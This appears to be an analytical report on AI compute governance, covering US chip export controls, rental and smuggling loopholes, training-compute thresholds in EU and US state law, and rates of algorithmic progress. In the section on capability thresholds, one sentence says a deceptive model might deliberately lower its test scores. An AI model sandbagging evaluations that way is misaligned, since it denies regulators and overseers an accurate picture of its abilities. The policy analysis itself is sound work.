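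Memory may hold back Chinese production of AI chips more than processors do. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's main maker of working memory, has been developing high-bandwidth memory, but until it or another Chinese firm can make enough, finished chips will depend on imported or stockpiled memory. An official judging a claim about Chinese output should therefore ask how many working chips have their memory attached, since processors without it add no computing power. The official should then convert that number into H100-equivalents, because a million slow chips might add less computing power than a few hundred thousand fast ones.

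Export controls give China a reason to build a separate chip industry, since buyers who cannot count on imports will pay more for a worse domestic product. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of their own proposal. The United States is also trying to spread production, and Congress set aside more than $50 billion over six years for American chip research and manufacturing, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. New American factories would make supply safer in a crisis over Taiwan, and they would weaken the controls less than new Chinese factories would because their chips would stay within the reach of US law.

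If the concentration is temporary, controls on chipmaking machines and memory deserve priority over controls on finished chips. A lithography machine can add many thousands of chips to China's stock, and its buyer also learns how to run a better factory, while a smuggled chip adds only one, which will be obsolete within a few years.

### How an export rule defines a chip

Export rules need numerical criteria because a customs officer cannot apply a ban on "powerful AI chips". The main metric is total processing performance (TPP), which is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it performs about half as many operations per second, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying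 by bit length stops a maker from changing a chip's rating just by quoting its speed at a different precision.

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 and the other a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed mattered because thousands of chips training one model must constantly share their results. Nvidia's A100, the leading chip until the H100 replaced it, met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and a speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

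Nvidia reduced the connection speed of the chips it sold to Chinese customers. It cut the A100's to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800, then did the same with the H100 to make the H800. The H800 had more than three times the rule's TPP threshold but was legal because of its slower connection. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. Its engineers wrote software that hid much of the delay in moving data between chips.

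The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, whatever the speed of its connections. The rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 faced the same restriction if its density reached 5.92. Without the density limit, a maker could have split a large processor into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, for the customer to join together. The rule kept the licence requirement for the whole of China (National Law Review, 2023).

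Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Its TPP was 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lighter of the two sets of restrictions began. The chip was slow at training, but its memory was faster than an H100's, which made it good at running trained models. The United States began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed a few months later to let sales resume.

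Companies will design chips to meet a published limit if the market is large enough. Before setting limits, rule-writers should therefore ask how capable the best legal chip would be and what a buyer could do with ten thousand of them. Several limits are harder to design around than one, but they need frequent revision, which is expensive for firms that plan a chip years before selling it.

### Selling H200s to China

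The United States relaxed its policy on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously, they presumed they would refuse. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as an H100 but more and faster memory, qualifies for this review, as does AMD's MI325X. The rules now limit memory bandwidth, which they did not when Nvidia designed the H20.

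The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that those customers need. It must also describe how the buyer will screen its customers, and name remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A U.S. laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test samples from every shipment to prevent stronger chips from being sold as weaker ones.

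A company may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. If it had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. The cap keeps the United States ahead in each product, but it rises with every American sale, so it sets no fixed limit on Chinese compute. An official worried about how large a model a Chinese company could train would want a limit on the total compute shipped to China instead.

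The US government takes a share of the money from chip sales to China through a tariff. Mondaq (2026) describes a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not meant for American use. The duty applies only within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory speed, which closely fit the H200 and the MI325X. Chips made in Taiwan incur it on their way to China because they must enter the United States for the laboratory tests.

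The relaxation covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for a Chinese company's data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. For years, though, Chinese companies could more easily use chips in Malaysia by renting them.

### Renting chips in other countries

A developer can train a model on chips in another country by renting time in a data centre and connecting over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the restrictions on China tightened. Companies built data centres there partly to sell computing time to Chinese customers, and this appeared legal under the law as BIS then enforced it.

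The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an earlier attempt to control the global spread of chips, never took effect in practice. It set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while still letting countries and companies that accepted security conditions buy large clusters. The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and nothing replaced it for about 18 months.

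The replacement, titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the weights of some models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

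A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed in the first section, those chips would take about 380 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3 cluster had about 2.7 times as much processing power as the limit, so the same training on 758 H100s would have taken about five months instead of two. The limit therefore slows a project of that size but doesn't rule it out.

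Holland & Knight explains that the limit applies to "linked data centers", meaning sites connected so that they work as a single pool, so a data-centre company can't stay under it by dividing its chips among several such sites. The duties can also apply to chips that a data centre already has. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner needs permission from BIS if it later starts serving restricted customers above the limit.

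Enforcement will depend on paperwork. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster at the new limit would be about one-thirteenth that size and could share a building with many lawful customers. The rule therefore requires suppliers to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

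Data centres already keep some of the records needed to track customers' compute use. Ansari notes that cloud companies record the type of chip and the hours each customer uses for billing. But each company sees only its own customers, and a customer who is turned away or is near a limit can go to another provider. Separate clusters are poorly suited to training one model together, though each can run copies of a finished model. A regulator would need reports from many providers in many countries, along with reliable information about company ownership, to work out how much compute a customer rents in total.

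Chips used only for recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, do not count towards the limit if someone files a report. The same chips could train a language model the next day, so BIS must either trust the operator or find a way to check what the chips are doing.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in the first five countries if the supplier reports its shipments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says these reports must be monthly. Some data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence, but it is unclear which ones qualify. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose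 their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia shares this information, it could help more than another American reporting requirement, because Malaysian officials can enter the data centres.

The law behind the rental limit is uncertain. BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since nothing is shipped to the customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to control such services. BIS now maintains that some rental was already forbidden. Its 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS says this always covered chips in another country if a Chinese company bought them or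 used more than half of their computing power. It has invited companies that read the rule differently to report themselves.

Congress could remove the doubt by passing the bill. Until then, a government planning around the rental limit has to allow for the chance that a court will strike it down. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Officials who did not want a rule may not enforce it vigorously.

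### Counting smuggled chips

Researchers have to estimate the number of smuggled chips indirectly, because smugglers do not report their sales. One method is to add up known cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide that the chips were going to China. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Court cases provide the firmest evidence, but adding them up gives only a minimum, because investigators miss an unknown number of shipments.

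In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took a total of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the low end, smuggling would have little effect on what Chinese developers can train, while at the high end it would be one of their main sources of advanced chips. The middle estimate can therefore mislead policymakers if it is quoted without the range.

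Another method is to subtract the chips with known owners from the total produced. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners, so hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no identified owner. That number is at least as large as any plausible estimate of smuggled chips, but most of the chips may well sit in ordinary data centres that nobody has listed, so it is not itself an estimate of smuggling.

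Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to tell smuggling from lawful rental. Its total assets grew about 90-fold in roughly a year, to almost $3 billion, according to the Associated Press. The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s China loophole* relays a CNN report that Megaspeed placed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia. US and Singaporean authorities have looked into whether some of its chips went on to China. The allegation is unproven, and Megaspeed, which denies it, has hired a law firm to count all its chips.

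Counting chips is the right test, and BIS could require a count from every large buyer in countries with a high risk of diversion. An inspector can check serial numbers against sales records without learning anything about the customers' work. The agency has little money for this. According to Mondaq, the 2026 budget set aside at least $10 million for enforcing the chip rules, which is about a third of 1 per cent of Megaspeed's assets. Supporters of the Chip Security Act want chips to confirm their location, which would make counts cheaper.

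### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

The evidence on how export controls have affected Chinese companies is indirect, because nobody can observe what they would have built with unlimited chips. If Epoch AI's count is roughly right, owners in China hold about 5.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, a small share for the world's second-largest economy. The figure omits chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the share may be small partly because of smaller budgets. The growth of rental in Southeast Asia is better evidence that the controls had an effect, since companies would have had less reason to go abroad for chips they could buy at home. It also suggests that many of them got the computing power they needed there.

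Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He has an interest in seeing the ban lifted, but he was also admitting a weakness to competitors. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed and the 2023 rule did not. Its success, which critics cite as proof that the controls failed, is therefore evidence against the 2022 connection limit but little evidence about the stricter 2023 rule. Chips also last for years, so a ban on new sales takes effect slowly, as the old stock wears out and becomes outdated.

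Nvidia argues that the controls backfire. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to about 50 per cent. He argued that Chinese customers had turned to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, giving those companies revenue to improve their products, while the United States lost both the sales and its influence over the software that Chinese developers use. Huang lobbied for looser rules and won approval for the H200 in January 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) makes a related complaint, that other governments were negotiating better access to foreign markets for their chip companies while Washington had negotiated none.

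Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake, but it could still be right that selling chips to China keeps developers there dependent on its products. That depends on whether Chinese companies would keep buying American chips if they could. China's government wants a domestic industry regardless of US policy, and in January it was uncertain, according to Mondaq, whether China would accept the H200. If Beijing limits imports to protect Huawei, American sales would do little to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. If it lets companies buy freely, H200s would weaken Huawei's position but also give Chinese developers far more compute in the next few years than Huawei alone could supply.

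The choice therefore depends partly on when a government expects the most dangerous systems to arrive. If it expects them within a few years, it has reason to restrict chips now and accept a stronger Chinese industry later. If it expects them in the 2030s, it should worry more that the supply chain will become less concentrated before it needs that concentration. In either case, it should track the total compute that Chinese developers can use, whether they own it, rent it or smuggle it. Under the rules of 2026, a supplier needs permission to equip a Malaysian data centre that will rent the equivalent of 800 H100s to Chinese companies, while BIS may license the sale of several hundred thousand H200s to China. If BIS grants many of those licences, the rental limit will make little difference to the total.

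## Training-compute thresholds in law

Compute thresholds apply to models, whereas export controls apply to chips before anyone uses them. A developer that uses, or plans to use, more than a set number of operations to train a model takes on legal duties. In the laws below, these are mostly duties to notify, test, publish and report. None of the laws forbids training a model above its threshold.

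### Estimating training compute

Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the software first makes a prediction, using every parameter (each single number in the model's weights) in one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Total training compute, C, is therefore roughly

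C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and 38 per cent of California's threshold of 10^26. To reach California's threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

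Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these P is the number in use. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, as in the earlier example of 10,000 chips. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40 per cent efficiency, V3's 2.8 million chip-hours come to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

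The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. The two figures for V3 differ by less than that. The margin matters near the threshold, where a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that really took 1.1 × 10^25. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers, unlike the TPP measure that American export rules use.

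### The EU's two thresholds

Under the lower EU threshold, the Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft proposed 10^22. The Commission explains that the draft relied partly on models that universities and non-profit groups trained purely for research. The threshold is only a guide. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is outside the category even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

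The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers from attack. Developers who release models free under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the basic duties, but lose those exemptions if the model poses systemic risk.

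Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher threshold. Because they book chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. The notice can therefore arrive months before release, which leaves time to arrange tests and security. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. However, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

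The developer has to add up all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic data (training material that a model generates). If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments doesn't count. If the new model learns from a larger model's outputs, the compute that trained the larger model doesn't count either, so a small model can gain much of a large one's ability while its own total stays low.

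According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a company that doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost millions of dollars. Removing a model's refusals can cost a few hundred dollars, so this rule does not cover the people who do that. The original developer has to consider, before release, what others could do with the weights.

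A developer can also argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. The Act ties that class to abilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The European Commission says this standard will rise as models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. A developer whose model is just over the threshold and far behind the leaders has a reasonable case for exemption, though its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because someone still needs to check that a dangerous model's safeguards work. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the class if its abilities or impact are comparable.

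### Thresholds in the United States

Executive Order 14110 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers who trained a model with more than that had to tell the government, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Ansari notes that the order also covered computing clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At 40 per cent efficiency, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the government could have learned of the capacity before anyone used it for a training run that large.

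The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded it sixfold without seeming to pose a new kind of risk. A general model can also have biological skills even if sequences make up only a small part of its training data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, doubt that a compute threshold suits specialised biological tools. These tools depend more on good data and need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many laboratories could cross a low threshold. Screening DNA orders is a better control for such tools.

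Since the order was revoked, states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both combine the 10^26 threshold with a test of the developer's revenue.

| Law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Test of the developer | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as a guide | None | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise training data |
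| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25, as a presumption | None | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Notify the government, report on security and red-teaming |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report critical incidents |
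| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

In California, every developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarize for the state the risks from their internal use of models. This last duty helps guard against loss of control, since a model can do damage before its release. Illinois's SB 315 also includes a revenue test.

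### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a way to identify models that deserve a closer look. They want tests of those models to determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. In her essay, Hooker calls thresholds in their current form "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She wrote it while working for Cohere, a model developer that published a policy primer based on it, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Developers have an interest in looser rules, but most of her points rest on evidence that anyone can check.

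Defenders of compute thresholds first claim that more compute makes a model more capable. Researchers have found scaling laws, regular relationships between training compute and a model's average error when predicting text. Hooker replies that these laws predict the error but not particular abilities, which may improve erratically, and that researchers often derive them from fewer than 100 models. A regulator cannot use them to work out how much compute a model needs before it can help make a weapon. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect predictor of error, error of ability, and ability of risk.

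Hooker also shows that small models can beat much larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. But Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Falcon therefore took only about five times as much compute, so the gap in parameters exaggerates the problem for a compute threshold. Falcon was also the older model, and improving methods lower the compute needed for a given ability. The comparison therefore shows that a fixed threshold corresponds to greater ability each year, but not that a developer using current methods gains nothing from more compute.

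DeepSeek's V3 is stronger evidence for Hooker's side. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed close to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. V3 took less than an eighth of that, well below the EU threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. That pattern has become less reliable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. A threshold far below the largest projects still covers both GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, so this evidence weakens the case for ranking models by compute more than the case for using a low threshold as a filter.

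Hooker argues that even if compute predicted ability perfectly, it would be a poor guide to danger. A threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. This would be a serious fault in a rule that banned or approved models, but it does less harm in a first filter, because the tests that follow can tell the two apart. The 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes the same distinction, arguing that compute should not decide whether a developer may go ahead with a risky activity. Existing law has similar filters, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although some large platforms are harmless.

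Heim and Koessler consider compute a practical measure because a developer can calculate it easily before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model or its data. Hooker objected in 2024 that the laws didn't define how to calculate it. For instance, they didn't specify how to count operations on shorter, less precise numbers, or how to treat a model made by averaging the weights of several others. The Commission's guidelines have since settled both questions for the EU, but they don't settle how to treat a product in which several models work together, each of them below the threshold. A developer could also report a false number, and regulators still have no independent way to check it.

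Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from its main body of text. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent for a large model. California and the EU count later training too, which looks like the better choice now that developers do much more of it. But neither total includes the compute a model uses when it answers questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this compute could make a model below a threshold as capable as one above it.

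A developer that evades a threshold by using less compute will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler contrast this with a test score, which a developer can lower on purpose while the model keeps the ability. Compute is also expensive, so thresholds tend to exclude small groups. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^25 FLOP project cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. The compute that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold over time.

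Hooker's complaint that nobody has justified the numbers is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler explain that in 2024 a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered the most advanced models and one of 10^26 covered only future models, but this does not show how much training compute makes a model dangerous. The Commission did publish a basis for its lower threshold, citing training-compute estimates for eight models of around a billion parameters that ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. However, these estimates cover only the compute such models typically take to train and do not measure what the models can do.

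How much a threshold's crudeness matters depends on the duty it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that registration has little downside and lets governments see what is being built, even if the threshold is crude. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and run a few tests. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a much larger mistake, and a better number would not entirely prevent it. Legislatures should therefore let regulators examine a model below the threshold when there is evidence of danger, as the EU has done.

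### How many models cross the thresholds

A regulator needs staff for every model that comes under its rules. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many such models there will be. Kumar and Manning projected that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would train released models, and divided this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median total number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contains 90 per cent of results.

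| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Counts made after 2023 fit the forecast so far. The method gives 23 models above 10^25 for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's data showed 24, though Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the record. By April 2025 Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by year's end, above the middle forecast but within the range. These counts are estimates, because many developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data.

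If the forecast is roughly right, about 48 models will cross the EU threshold in 2028, or almost one a week. The regulator may have fewer than that to oversee, because some models never reach the European market and some only make images or video. But the forecast could also understate the workload, because the database leaves out less notable models and the forecast ignores companies that modify other developers' models.

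One response is to raise the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to move the EU's to 10^26 and review it periodically. By Kumar and Manning's figures, this would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years, since 81 models will be above 10^26 at the end of 2028, compared with 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2026. It would also exempt models such as Llama 3.1 405B from the systemic-risk duties, regardless of their capabilities. If better methods make such models more capable for the same compute, protecting against a fixed level of danger requires a lower threshold, but a regulator with a fixed staff needs a higher one. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold can reasonably rise as evaluators learn which models are harmless, or as society gets better at handling attacks.

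Someone has to make this choice regularly. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of Parliament, whereas California's technology department can only recommend that the legislature change the state's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds for a treaty that an expert panel would revise. A regulator could also keep the low threshold for notification and reserve the expensive duties for models that do badly in a first round of tests. The number of notices would still grow, but a short notice takes much less time to read than a full safety assessment.

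### Capability, size and rank as triggers

Governments could attach duties to what a model can do instead of how much compute its training used. Capabilities are a more direct measure of danger, but the regulator would have to know much more. It would need a sound test for each danger, enough access to the model to get its best performance, and staff who can interpret the results. Heim and Koessler warn that small changes in the wording of a question can change a score, that failing a test does not prove a model lacks an ability, and that a developer or a deceptive model might deliberately lower the score. The regulator would also have to set how much text a model may process during a test. In AISI's cyber tests, models got further when they could process more text, so the same model could pass or fail depending on the limit.

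Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, so a rule based only on measured capability cannot require a developer to secure the weights at the start of training. Such a rule works better as a second stage, in which test results determine the safeguards a model needs before the developer uses it internally or releases it. Governments that want to move towards capability thresholds should pay for testers now, because the tests are useful under any of these rules.

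A developer's size is far easier to establish. A regulator can read revenue from audited accounts, as long as the law says how to treat parent companies and subsidiaries. But a new company can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything, and a state laboratory may have no revenue at all. Spending on compute is a better guide to what a developer can build. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included a spending test, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. Later amendments replaced this test with one based on revenue.

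A regulator applying a spending test needs to see the developer's internal accounts and decide how to price the use of chips the developer already owns. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million, a model could have crossed 10^26 operations without meeting New York's $100 million test. As chips improve, a fixed sum buys more compute, so the largest exempt model grows each year. Revenue or spending can sensibly determine how much paperwork a company must do, but neither should excuse it from telling the government about a very large training run.

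A relative threshold would apply duties to the models nearest the frontier, however large those are. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold of one-tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. They forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet it from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, which would let the regulator plan its staffing. Hooker prefers to rank general and biological models separately on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent.

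Both versions require the regulator to know about every developer's models, including secret ones. To find the top tenth, it must also decide which models to rank, because including thousands of trivial ones would greatly enlarge the group it has to examine. Developers would also face uncertainty, because a rival's project could move the threshold while they were training. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a fixed number every few months.

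A relative threshold also exempts models that remain dangerous. Suppose the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at one-tenth of that would exempt a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, even if better training had made it capable of helping with a biological attack. An attacker only needs a model that is capable enough, even if better ones exist. A relative threshold is a reasonable way to direct scarce testers towards unfamiliar abilities, but duties that guard against a known danger should continue to apply to every model with the dangerous ability.

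## How quickly dangerous capabilities become cheaper and spread

A compute threshold stays fixed until somebody changes the law, but the compute needed to build a model with a given ability falls every year. Four things make such a model cheaper to build. Chips improve, so each dollar buys more operations. Developers find better training methods, so training takes fewer operations. Some developers train on the outputs of a stronger model, which saves them part of the work its makers did. And when a company publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to train it.

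Cheaper chips reduce the cost of a given capability most slowly, since the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, or grows only 1.4 times a year. Better training methods can reduce it much faster. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. At the two-year doubling rate, cheaper chips alone would have cut the cost only to about $250.

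### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. At a factor of 3 a year, a result that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP this year will take 3 × 10^24 next year. New models tend to be larger than old ones and trained on more text, so researchers have to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data.

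Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law for the error a model makes when predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that would remain however large the model grew. The other letters are constants. They then let N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more data than they really were. They measured the improvement in methods by the growth rate that best fitted 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3, though anything from about 1.8 to 6 fits the data.

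This estimate covers only pre-training. It leaves out better fine-tuning and better ways of using a finished model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance on tasks instead. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, on which a model scores 50 per cent when its ability equals the test's difficulty. They then related each model's ability, C, to its training compute, F:

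C = k × log(F) + b

The number k is how much ability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. As methods improve, b rises, and a developer can reach the same ability C with less compute F. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives an estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development, looked at how quickly other developers catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability on a widely used index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median estimate across levels was a 16-fold fall in compute each year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold.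 In one example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba outperformed the company's model from seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute.

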